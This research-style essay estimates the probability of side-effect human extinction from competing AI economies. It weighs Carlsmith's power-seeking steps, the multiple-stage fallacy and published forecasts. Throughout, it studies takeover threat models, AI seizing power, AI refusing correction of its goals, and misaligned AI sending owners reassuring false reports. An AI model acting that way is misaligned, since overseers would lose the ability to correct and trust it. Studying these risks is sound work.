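Humanity could keep control and still die out if nearly everyone accepted replacement by machines, but such wide agreement seems unlikely. If only the owners of the machines accepted it, as Critch's successionists do, everyone else would have lost control. People might also keep the power to act but argue about who should act first until the farms are gone. So extinction doesn't require humanity as a whole to lose control, but the people who want humanity to survive must fail to stop the process.

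AI systems that care about people could still kill them by failing to cooperate, a problem economists call a tragedy of the commons. Suppose 100 equal firms run by such systems produce smoke that will make the air unbreathable. Each firm would give up 10 per cent of its resources to be certain that people survive, and switching to cleaner factories would take only 5 per cent. But if one firm's switch raises people's chance of survival by only one percentage point, it is worth just 0.1 per cent of that firm's resources, so the firm doesn't switch. All 100 firms reason the same way, and people die even though every firm would have given up twice what the switch required to save them.

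These firms would all gain from a deal, and they may be able to inspect one another's software to check that everyone keeps it. A sealed refuge would be easier, because a firm willing to give up a tenth of its resources could build and maintain one without anyone else's agreement. So firms that care about people might still cause mass death, but it is much harder to explain why they would let the last people die. Extinction doesn't strictly require indifference, but it is much less likely without it.

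The story can work without competition if every firm is indifferent to people. Each firm would then cover farmland with solar panels because the panels earn more than crops, whether or not it had close rivals. Competition explains how cautious owners and caring firms lose out, so it matters only if some exist. But at least one of the two conditions, competition or indifference, must hold, because caring firms under no competitive pressure would leave the farmland alone.

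An authority able to stop the process might exist but side with machine industry. For example, a state that has automated police and gets nearly all its revenue from automated firms could quickly close a mine, but instead uses compulsory purchase to remove farmers who refuse to sell their land. Those farmers would be better off with no state, because they have to fight the police as well as the firms. If one such state ruled the world, the scenario would be a takeover, but several could coexist in a multipolar world. The condition should therefore be that no authority uses its power to protect people.

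Extinction requires damage on Earth, though growth doesn't have to be confined there, because industry could spread into space while also taking over the farmland. If industry leaves people enough land, water and breathable air, they may be poor and powerless, but they don't die out. Damage here includes shutting people out of farmland, because they can't grow food on it without access, even if the soil is good.

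Even slow growth is enough if it never stops and people have almost no chance of regaining the power to limit it. Suppose, for illustration, that people who have lost control have a 1 per cent chance each year of getting it back. Growth of 3 per cent a year would take 190 years to produce dangerous waste heat, and the chance that people still lack control by then is 15 per cent. An economy that doubles every year would take eight years, and the chance is 92 per cent. If the yearly chance of regaining control is only 0.1 per cent, the chance that people still lack it after 190 years rises to 83 per cent.

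### Two requirements instead of six

Only the damage to the Earth is strictly required. The other conditions describe ways in which something that might have protected people fails to do so. This suggests a shorter list:

- Industry grows large enough to make the Earth unlivable if nobody restrains it.
- Every possible protector fails, whether human owners, AI systems that care, or an authority.

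The words "if nobody restrains it" prevent double counting. Without them, the two requirements would partly overlap, because the Earth can become unlivable only if the protectors fail to prevent it.

Extinction requires every protector to fail both at preventing the damage and at sheltering people from it. Prevention may need nearly everyone's cooperation, because a single large actor that doesn't cooperate can ruin the air for everyone. But one rich protector could run a shelter alone.

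The list of protectors is slightly too short. Strikers own no machines and hold no office, but they can stop a factory that still needs workers, so "human owners" should include anyone whose cooperation the economy still needs. A firm that keeps people alive for profit, or because it suspects that someone is testing it in a simulation, should count alongside firms that care about people, because it has the same effect. With these additions, the shorter list covers every way of surviving that the six conditions were meant to rule out, except physical limits on growth, which belong to the requirement about damage.

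The two requirements also cover some extinctions that competing AI economies don't cause. A single AI that seized power and paved the planet would meet both. The scenario here also requires a multipolar world and deaths that are a by-product, but these conditions identify the kind of extinction and don't make it more deadly. An estimate of the probability of the two requirements alone therefore covers a wider risk than side-effect extinction without a takeover.

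Competition and speed no longer appear as requirements, but they still affect how likely the protectors are to fail.

### Multiplying conditional probabilities

To find the probability that several things all happen, you multiply, but each probability must assume that the earlier things have happened. For three events *A*, *B* and *C*:

P(*A* and *B* and *C*) = P(*A*) × P(*B* given *A*) × P(*C* given *A* and *B*)

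By the chain rule, the probability that two conditions both hold is the probability of the first multiplied by the probability of the second given the first. Suppose a hospital has two backup generators, and each fails in one in ten power cuts. If they fail for unrelated reasons, both fail in one in a hundred power cuts. If they share a fuel tank and fail only when it is empty, the second always fails when the first does, so both fail in one in ten.

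*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) applies the same caution to three possible outcomes of an AI catastrophe: biological extinction, the permanent loss of civilisation, and the permanent loss of human agency. Multiplying the chances of avoiding each one doesn't generally give the chance of avoiding all three, because nobody has shown that the outcomes are independent.

The next table uses invented probabilities to illustrate the arithmetic. Competition has no row because it works through the other conditions. Multiplying the five numbers gives 4.2 per cent. The last column shows the result of leaving out one condition's number, in case that condition is unnecessary.

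| Condition | Illustrative probability, given the rows above | Result without this condition |
|---|---|---|
| Humans lose control | 0.4 | 10.5% |
| No authority stops the process | 0.6 | 7% |
| AI systems are indifferent | 0.5 | 8.4% |
| Growth on Earth is large enough to be lethal | 0.5 | 8.4% |
| Growth is fast | 0.7 | 6% |

Leaving out a condition raises the total more when that condition is less likely. Indifference and speed can both be replaced in the story, and leaving out both gives 12 per cent. Lethal growth has no replacement, so the total without it, 8.4 per cent, is better read as the estimate of someone who is certain that unrestrained industry would ruin the Earth.

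Only the 6 per cent is exact, because no other number in the table depends on growth being fast. The other results rely on the remaining probabilities staying the same when a condition is removed, which is doubtful. For example, people who keep control are more likely to have a working government. If the chance of having no effective authority were 0.2 instead of 0.6 in worlds where people keep control, the total without the first condition would be 6.3 per cent, not 10.5.

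A condition that has a substitute should not simply disappear from the calculation. Growiec and Prettner use a formula for AI doom with two branches:

*p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If the third step doesn't happen, a fourth can still lead to extinction. Similarly, extinction is possible without indifference. Suppose AI systems that do care still have a 20 per cent chance of letting everyone die through failed cooperation. The 0.5 for indifference then becomes 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 0.6, and the total rises from 4.2 to 5 per cent. Treating indifference as irrelevant would raise the total much further, to 8.4 per cent.

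### Carlsmith's six steps

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated a different risk, that AI systems will permanently disempower nearly all of humanity by 2070. He multiplied the probabilities of a series of steps, each assuming that the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI that plans strategically and beats the best humans at tasks that bring power | 65% |
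| There are strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| It is much harder to build a version that won't seek power in unintended ways than one that will but still looks attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| This grows until nearly all humans are permanently disempowered | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

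The product of the probabilities for each step is about 5 per cent, and Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10 per cent in May 2022. He was unsure of these numbers. When he tried low and high values for every step, the result ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate varied between 1 and 10 per cent depending on his mood.

His argument doesn't need a single dominant AI. He points out that chimpanzees have no say in what humans do to them, even though no one person or institution rules the world. But he leaves out catastrophes that don't centre on power-seeking, such as a mining company's AI poisoning a region while doing exactly what its owner wants. His 5 per cent therefore can't serve as an estimate for side-effect extinction, though someone could use his method to make one.

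Carlsmith anticipated three objections to multiplying the probabilities of successive steps. People may not adjust their estimates enough when they assume the earlier steps have happened. If they hesitate to call any step nearly certain, each extra step lowers the final probability. And the conclusion can be true even if a step is false, which makes the product a lower bound. He also warned that necessary steps can go unstated in a short argument. As a check, he rewrote his six-step argument with three steps, at 65, 35 and 20 per cent, and again got about 5 per cent. The agreement is weak evidence because he was already used to thinking in six steps.

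### The multiple-stage fallacy

Yudkowsky thinks people shouldn't make estimates this way at all. He coined the term "multiple-stage fallacy" for listing many stages, giving each a moderate probability, and multiplying the probabilities to get a tiny number.

His main example, from the wiki entry *multiple stage fallacy*, is a forecast the statistician Nate Silver made in August 2015. Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump had to pass to become the Republican candidate for president and gave him at most a 50 per cent chance at each, or about 2 per cent overall. By late March, Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied at most a 25 per cent chance of the nomination, while prediction markets gave Trump 75 per cent. A low estimate in advance may have been reasonable, but Silver was wrong to assume that a candidate who had survived four stages would still have only an even chance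 at the next one.

Yudkowsky calls the method "a doomed methodology" and names three problems with it: people fail to update on the earlier stages having happened, they overlook other routes to the same outcome, and they avoid extreme probabilities.

Jeff Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended breaking a prediction into steps and estimating each one. Yudkowsky had criticised Kaufman's estimate of whether cryonics, the freezing of people in the hope of reviving them later, would work. Kaufman replied that his probabilities were conditional and that he had looked for other ways it could work and found none likely enough to matter. He agreed that it is hard to properly imagine that several surprising things have already happened. But he pointed out that companies regularly predict how many people will buy a product by estimating how many will complete each step towards a purchase,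 and said this works much better than guessing the final number. Those companies can usually measure each step, however, which nobody can do for the steps towards human extinction.

Nate Soares sharpened the objection in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, arguing that someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain about each of *n* steps will end up with a probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. That gives about 1.5 per cent for six steps and 12.5 per cent for three, and Carlsmith's 5 per cent falls between the two. Soares's own numbers gave 77 per cent with three steps and 69 per cent with six. He took the drop as a sign that he was making the same mistake.

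He also argued that survival may need several things to go right. In his example, humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research community. If these have probabilities of 50, 75 and 60 per cent, the chance of survival is 22.5 per cent. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three hold.

Soares's point also applies to the protectors. If an authority has a 70 per cent chance of noticing the danger in time, the same chance of then passing a limit, and the same chance of then enforcing it, it succeeds only 34 per cent of the time. Three protectors with these odds would all fail 28 per cent of the time even if their failures were independent, which is far more often than someone might expect with three separate safeguards.

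Carlsmith thinks arguments differ in how many separate things they really require. A prediction that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, needs every part to be true, so multiplying their probabilities is the right way to judge it. If one underlying cause makes several steps likely together, he would make that cause a separate step. For Silver's forecast, that cause might have been that Trump was a very good campaigner.

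A more recent exchange shows how hard this advice is to apply. The philosophy blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five probabilities to get 2.6 per cent: 90 per cent that anyone builds superintelligent agents, 30 per cent that ordinary training fails to align them, 30 per cent that better methods fail too, 40 per cent that nobody shuts them down after a near miss, and 80 per cent that they can then kill or disempower everyone. He knew about the fallacy and said that he had conditioned each step on the earlier ones. Max Harms, a researcher at MIRI, replied that saying so isn't enough. He also thought the five steps didn't properly cover the worlds most relevant here, in which AI gradually disempowers or outcompetes people.

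Harms gave an example in which careless multiplication makes the risk look too high. Without any evidence about AI, someone might feel that 99 per cent is a reasonable chance of surviving it in any given year. Splitting the next century into years and multiplying their survival chances together then gives an alarming 63 per cent chance of extinction.

Long lists of alternatives can cause the same error, as the title of the forum post *disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* suggests. Critch and Krueger's human fragility argument needs checking for this, because it adds up many unlikely ways of making the Earth unlivable. If there were ten independent ways, each with a 10 per cent chance, the chance of at least one happening would be 65 per cent. But if all ten happen only in worlds where industry grows several hundredfold, and that growth has a 10 per cent chance, the chance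 of at least one happening can't exceed 10 per cent.

The fallacy is a good reason to distrust a calculation that treats all six conditions as separate and necessary, because several have substitutes and some share causes. Reducing the list to two requirements deals with the substitutes, but it doesn't establish how likely the protectors are to fail together.

### Protectors that fail for the same reason

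A second example, again with invented numbers, shows how much this matters. In 30 per cent of possible worlds, each of the three protectors has a 90 per cent chance of failing. In the other 70 per cent, each has a 10 per cent chance. Within each type of world, the protectors fail independently.

On average, each protector fails 34 per cent of the time, because 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. If you multiply this average by itself three times, the chance that all three fail seems to be about 4 per cent. The correct calculation treats the two types of world separately:

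0.3 × 0.9³ + 0.7 × 0.1³ = 0.219

All three fail in about 22 per cent of cases, more than five times the rate implied by the averages. The chain rule gives the same answer if each probability is conditional on the earlier failures.

| Event | Probability | Chance of being in a bad world once it has happened |
|---|---|---|
| One protector fails | 34% | 79% |
| Another fails, given that failure | 74% | 97% |
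| The last fails, given both failures | 88% | 99.7% |

Each failure is evidence of a bad world, so it makes the next failure more likely. Yudkowsky thinks people don't update enough in this way. If unrestrained industry would ruin the Earth in half the worlds of each type, the chance of extinction is 11 per cent, compared with 2 per cent if you multiply the average probabilities.

Adding a fourth protector with the same weakness hardly helps, because all four would still fail in 20 per cent of cases. Halving the share of bad worlds reduces the chance that the original three all fail from 22 to 11 per cent.

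All three protectors could depend on alignment, so one technical failure could disable them all. If developers solve alignment well, owners have the loyal AI systems that Christiano describes, and governments have the honest advisers that Shulman's argument relies on. Developers who can reliably shape what an AI wants can also make it care whether people live. If alignment fails, owners may receive reassuring reports until it is too late, governments can't trust their AI advisers' forecasts, and AI systems that don't care whether people live run the factories.

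In his replies to Soares, Carlsmith doubted that the difficulty of alignment has much to do with how well civilisation responds. The difficulty depends on the technology, while the response depends largely on people and institutions. But if governments rely on AI advisers to understand the danger, misalignment also weakens their response.

Critch would probably object that the worlds with good alignment aren't so safe, because loyal AI systems can serve owners who can't agree to slow down. If competition made each protector fail half the time even in those worlds, all three would fail in 31 per cent of cases overall, and more than a quarter of those failures would occur in worlds where alignment had gone well. Solving alignment would still remove most, but not all, of the risk in this example.

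One protector's failure can also make another more likely to succeed. Carlsmith expects serious AI accidents to lead to product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. If owners lose control of their factories publicly and early enough, frightened voters may demand an authority they would otherwise have opposed. Such reactions would bring the chance that all three fail below 22 per cent, provided the government can still act by then.

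## Published probability estimates and the assumptions behind them

Very few people have published a probability that competing AI economies will cause human extinction as a side effect. Critch has published two very different estimates. Most other figures are for human extinction from AI in general, or for a broader disaster that people could survive.

### Critch's figures from 2021 and 2024

In a 2021 argument with Shulman in the comments under his post, Critch described a race to the bottom between two or more cultures. Each culture gradually gives up control over its technology and lets it become less safe, until humanity dies out involuntarily. He gave this at least a 10 per cent chance of happening this century, and gave a takeover by a single AI system or group at most about 3 per cent. He presented these numbers as bets he would buy at 10 per cent and sell at 3, so they are limits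 rather than best guesses. He said both had fallen a good deal over the previous three years because computer scientists had begun to discuss such dangers and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

Critch was much more pessimistic in *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), where he gave humanity a 15 per cent chance of surviving to 2050. He estimated a 35 per cent chance that humanity would lose control of one of the first AGI systems and die out as a result, and a further 50 per cent chance that people would survive that danger but gradually cede the Earth to AGI, until pollution, exhausted resources, armed conflict or all three killed them.

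Critch's 50 per cent is a share of all possible futures, but people can cede control gradually only in the 65 per cent where they survive the first danger. If they do survive it, his estimate of the chance of extinction is 50 ÷ 65, or about 77 per cent. He places 80 per cent of the 50 per cent, or 40 per cent of all futures, between 2030 and 2040, with the last deaths in the 2040s.

It is hard to tell how far his view moved. The 10 per cent was a minimum, so a higher figure doesn't contradict it. Losing control of one early system may not mean that a single system takes over the world, so the 35 per cent and the 3 per cent could describe different events. In 2021 he described an involuntary extinction, but by 2024 he thought a small part of humanity would in effect consent to it.

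The 50 per cent also includes armed conflict, so it covers more than side-effect extinction. Critch doesn't say how much of it comes from war. If war accounted for a fifth, 40 percentage points would remain, or 62 per cent given survival of the first danger.

### What a 77 per cent estimate requires

An outcome can't be more likely than any condition it requires. If Critch gives gradual extinction a 77 per cent chance, he must give each condition it requires at least 77 per cent. If it required five conditions, all equally likely given the ones before, each would need a probability of about 95 per cent. For his 2021 estimate of 10 per cent, each would have needed only about 63 per cent.

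Critch must therefore be fairly sure that no authority will stop the process. He says the main thing that could prevent this kind of extinction is worldwide coordination to protect the industries that serve people. If such coordination would reliably prevent extinction, he can't put the chance of coordination above 23 per cent.

He must also expect fast growth. He thinks AGI is 80 per cent likely to exist by the end of 2029, and if it arrives then, industry has about 20 years to make the Earth unlivable. Energy use would have to grow by 22 per cent a year to reach 50 times its present level in that time, which is the upper end of the range in which solar panels could cause a worldwide famine. It would have to grow by 33 per cent a year to reach 300 times, where waste heat would add about 10 °C. Binder's robot economy could grow that fast once heavy industry dominated it. But the famine or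 heat would also have to kill the last people in remote places and refuges, and an estimate of 77 per cent requires their survival to be unlikely.

Critch's estimate requires confidence that the 1 to 10 per cent of people who tolerate an economy without humans will prevail over everyone else. The AI need not be indifferent to humans, since obedient AI could serve successionist owners just as well.

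### Objections to the 2024 estimate

One commenter under Critch's 2024 post asked why industry would be what kills people. Most of the ways the commenter could imagine humans losing control of AI and going extinct within ten years involve technology that gives attackers a large advantage over defenders. If such technology existed, the commenter argued, someone would probably kill everyone with it, on purpose or by accident, before industry could do so slowly. Critch agreed about extinctions that finish within a decade, but replied that his estimate also covers those that take until 2050. His reply doesn't explain what would stop anyone from using the more dangerous technology in the meantime. If the commenter is right, much of the 50 per cent should be attributed to wars and accidents rather than to industry.

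The same commenter asked how industries that serve people could keep the law on their side without economic, political or military power. Critch had no model of how they could. He answered that people must, almost by definition, keep some power over machines to survive, and that he wants to preserve the influence they have as healthcare customers.

Another commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose human extinction hold most of the world's wealth and political power. They might disagree about whether extinction was coming or which policies would prevent it, but AI could help them with both questions, and a gradual process would give them years to use that help. This objection is a serious problem for an estimate that relies on a small minority prevailing. Critch answers that the minority will gain power as the economy changes, but he doesn't show that it would gain enough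 before the majority noticed.

Other commenters were closer to Critch's view. One argued that machines can multiply so easily that anything made only for humans soon becomes too small to matter, so people survive only if machines share what they have. Another saw no strong reason to think early loss of control is a bigger risk than gradual, multipolar extinction, but gave lower probabilities than Critch did.

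### What working alignment would do to the estimate

Shulman wrote in 2021 that reasonably effective alignment, meaning AI that tries to help its users and doesn't lie to them or murder them, would remove "a supermajority of the risk". He didn't say how large a supermajority he meant.

Let *r* be the risk if alignment fails, *q* the chance that it works, and *e* the share of the risk it removes when it does. Then

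risk = *r*(1 − *qe*)

The table uses Critch's 77 per cent for *r* and two possible readings of "supermajority".

| Chance that alignment works | Alignment removes two-thirds of the risk | Alignment removes nine-tenths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 42% |
| 80% | 36% | 22% |
| 95% | 28% | 11% |

If Shulman is right, the estimate falls by at least a third in every case, but it gets close to 10 per cent only if alignment is very likely to work and would remove nearly all the risk. Starting with half of Critch's figure halves each result.

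Critch would reject this use of his number. His 77 per cent estimate is conditional on people having survived the first AGI systems, and he expects AI to become obedient enough to do all human work on request. So *q* is already high in the futures he is considering, and the two men's disagreement is about *e*, which Critch must think is small.

David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of "Gradual Disempowerment", takes a position between theirs. On the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he called honest AI advice the biggest reason for hope. But he warned that everyone can see a disaster coming and still fail to prevent it, as with the First World War. He also thinks governments may keep fully loyal AI for themselves and give citizens a restricted version that won't help them organise against the state. Restricting citizens' AI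 matters more for disempowerment than for extinction, because Shulman's argument relies on governments getting honest advice, and leaders who want to live have a reason to listen to it.

### The researcher survey of 2020

The survey that comes closest to this question is now six years old. In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett (2021), in *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, asked 135 researchers at organisations working on AI safety and governance which disasters they found most likely. Seventy-five replied. The survey told them to assume that AI had already caused an existential catastrophe, and to divide the probability among five scenarios and "other":

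- A single hostile AI system quickly becomes able to dominate the world.
- Several systems that have accidentally learned to seek influence fail catastrophically, and humans die out or lose all influence.
- AI systems pursue goals that are easy to measure instead of what people want, and humans permanently lose some influence.
- Developments in AI make a war between humans much worse.
- Someone deliberately misuses AI.

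The median answer was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". The means were 15 to 18 per cent for the five scenarios and 25 per cent for "other". A person who knew nothing might give each of the six options about 17 per cent, so the averages are weak evidence of which scenario is more likely.

Individual researchers were much more opinionated. For each scenario, at least one researcher gave a probability of 70 per cent or more, while 89 per cent gave at least two scenarios 10 per cent or less each. Yet they reported low confidence, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 to 6.

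None of the five scenarios matches the one examined here, and Critch published the Production Web only after the survey. A researcher who had something similar in mind could have counted it under "other", or under easily measured goals, although that scenario describes a loss of influence rather than death. If a researcher gave an AI existential catastrophe a 10 per cent probability and assigned 20 per cent of that to "other", all the disasters missing from the list would together have a probability of 2 per cent. Clarke and colleagues advised readers to take the results "with a grain of salt", partly because the scenarios can overlap. They also said that scenarios like those in the new stories by Critch and Christiano deserved more study.

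### Surveys and forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Newer surveys ask about broader outcomes. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the median answers for two levels of AI progress. In the slow case, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant. In the rapid case, it matches or beats the best humans at mental and physical work.

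| AI progress by 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The five-year limit would exclude some gradual disasters. A famine that killed half of humanity at a constant rate over 40 years would kill only about 8 per cent of people in each five-year period. But if it continued until nobody was left, it would have to kill more than 10 per cent in some five-year period near the end. So an expert who gives a catastrophe of this size a 10 per cent chance by 2100 can't consistently give side-effect extinction a higher chance by then, unless that expert wouldn't count deaths from lost farmland as caused by AI. Critch gave gradual extinction a 50 per cent chance by 2050. That is ten times the chance the median expert gave any AI catastrophe of this size by that date, even assuming rapid progress.

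Duvenaud's estimate is nearly as high as Critch's but is for a different outcome. In the same interview, which Rob Wiblin recorded in August 2025, he put the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70 to 80 per cent. By "doom" he meant the destruction of much of what humanity values, which some people could survive. He expects a long and possibly pleasant period in which people enjoy luxury apartments while the machine economy grows. The danger comes once that economy has doubled enough times to make land or power scarce. Others may then think it selfish to use an acre of sunlight for a few humans instead of for millions of virtual beings.

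He admitted that he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people wouldn't keep a small income forever. He also thinks the most likely future is partial disempowerment, followed by an alignment failure or a quick takeover by someone. Extinction as a side effect can therefore make up only part of his 70 to 80 per cent estimate, and he doesn't say how much.

One person's probability estimates for extinction and disempowerment can differ widely. AI Impacts' *Interview on the strength of the evidence for AI risk claims* reports that an anonymous professor who works on alignment at a major AI company gives a 25 per cent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100 and an 85 per cent chance that it permanently disempowers humanity. If extinction counts as a form of disempowerment, it makes up less than a third of the professor's probability of disempowerment.

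Other surveys combine extinction with permanent disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median estimate of 25 per cent for either outcome before 2100, with answers ranging from 5 to 95 per cent. One of them put extinction alone below 10 per cent. The organisers had invited people who already worked on such risks, so the group was probably more worried than AI researchers in general.

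### Growiec and Prettner's formula

Growiec and Prettner split the probability of AI doom into four parts. The first, *p*₁, is the chance that AI able to outperform people at every economically valuable task arrives within some chosen period. If it does, *p*₂ is the chance that it takes over the most important decisions. If it takes over, *p*₃ is the chance that its goals conflict with human flourishing. Finally, *p*₄ is the chance that an AI whose goals are good at first won't correct them when they later turn out to be wrong. Two routes lead to doom:

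p(doom) = *p*₁*p*₂*p*₃ + *p*₁*p*₂(1 − *p*₃)*p*₄

If all four are 0.5, the first route has a probability of 12.5 per cent and the second 6.25 per cent, for a total of about 19 per cent. The second route includes some disasters much like the Production Web. For example, rapid growth might release pollutants whose dangers appear only later, and the AI might then refuse to change course.

Growiec and Prettner chose inputs that roughly reproduce well-known people's overall estimates. They call these inputs numerical illustrations and warn readers not to attribute them to those people. As far as they know, nobody has yet asked experts for the four probabilities separately.

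| Scenario | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | Result | Published estimate it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies | 0.95 | 1 | 1 | – | 95% | Eliezer Yudkowsky, over 95% |
| Chances Are Slim | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 85% | Dan Hendrycks, over 80% |
| 20% for Alignment or Control | 0.95 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 73% | Daniel Kokotajlo, 70% |
| Aligned ASI Possible | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 48% | Geoffrey Hinton, 50% |
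| Radically Agnostic | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 19% | Yoshua Bengio, 20% |
| Machines of Loving Grace | 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 20% | Dario Amodei, 10–25% |
| Grok Will Know Better | 1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 15% | Elon Musk, 10–20% |
| Nothing Ever Changes | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.38% | "Superforecasters", 0.38% |
| Unfriendly AI never gets built | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01% | Yann LeCun, under 0.01% |

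The published estimates are uncertain. The table lists 50 per cent for Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, but Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his estimate as 10 to 20 per cent. He has said that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "just making a wild guess".

Many sets of inputs give the same total, so the total alone doesn't show how much an estimate should change when one input changes. "Radically Agnostic" and "Machines of Loving Grace" both come to about 20 per cent. If competition made it certain that people would hand over their decisions (*p*₂ = 1), the first would rise to 38 per cent and the second to 65 per cent. If AI always accepted correction (*p*₄ = 0), they would fall to 13 and 9 per cent.

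The formula is also too broad for this scenario. "Takeover" includes people voluntarily giving up decisions, so *p*₂ covers both a violent seizure of power and the slow handover in the Production Web. "Doom" includes permanent disempowerment. The formula has no term for competition, or for whether industry ruins the Earth. Growiec and Prettner say in a note that a lasting balance of power among several AIs would be bad for people's influence and access to resources, but the formula has no separate branch for it.

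Doom can leave people alive, so estimating the chance of extinction also requires the probability that doom kills everyone. Greenblatt thinks extinction is about 25 per cent likely if AI takes over. Applying that figure to both routes to doom in "Radically Agnostic" lowers its estimate from 19 per cent to about 5 per cent. The 5 per cent would still include deliberate killing by a single dominant AI.

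### Why general estimates can't stand in for this one

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes a 2023 survey in which half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of AI causing human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment at 5 per cent or more. The article criticises how AI Impacts, which ran the survey, framed its questions. Even if the questions had been framed well, we couldn't tell how much of that 5 per cent came from the risk of competing AI economies killing people as a side effect.

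Side-effect extinction is one kind of AI extinction, so a person's estimate for AI extinction in general sets an upper limit on its probability, but only if they considered side effects when they answered. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that discussion usually concentrates on abrupt disasters and often neglects those that build up through many smaller, connected disruptions. Someone who gives 5 per cent while thinking only of an AI takeover may raise the figure after hearing about the Production Web.

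General estimates also change for different reasons, depending on which risks they reflect. Better security against rogue AI agents should lower the risk of takeover, but it would do little about obedient firms that buy up farmland. A treaty protecting farmland would address that second risk but do little to prevent takeover. Two people could both put the probability of human extinction from AI at 10 per cent and disagree completely about which of these measures would reduce it.

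### Where named authors disagree most

The table ranks the six conditions by how much their best-known supporters and critics disagree. The order is a judgement, because few of these people have given a probability for any individual condition.

| Rank | Condition | More inclined to expect it | More doubtful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Indifference | Soares, Yudkowsky | Christiano, Greenblatt |
| 2 | No coordinating authority | Critch | Shulman |
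| 3 | Competition | Critch | Christiano |
| 4 | Speed | Binder, Davidson | Acemoglu, Jones and Tonetti |
| 5 | Loss of effective control | Kulveit, Duvenaud | Christiano, Jedlička |
| 6 | Lethal growth on Earth | Soares, Yudkowsky | Few have examined it |

Indifference comes first because the two sides disagree so widely about it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect misaligned AI to have no motive strong enough to spare people, while Greenblatt gives an 85 per cent chance that it would have at least a small one. Critch's 77 per cent estimate on authority is hard to reconcile with Shulman's belief that honest advisers would lead governments to act. The dispute about competition is narrower, because Critch and Christiano agree that supporting people would take almost no resources in the long run and disagree only about the early years.

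The forecasts of speed differ enormously, but much of the disagreement arises because they address different questions: Acemoglu looked only ten years ahead, while Binder assumed full automation. The dispute over control is also smaller than it looks, since Christiano agrees that badly aligned AI could take control from its owners. Jedlička's objection that societies would resist is a more direct challenge.

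Growth on Earth comes last because Soares, Christiano and Greenblatt all accept that unrestrained industry could kill everyone. Their agreement is weak evidence, since none has worked out in detail how much industry it would take to kill the last survivors.
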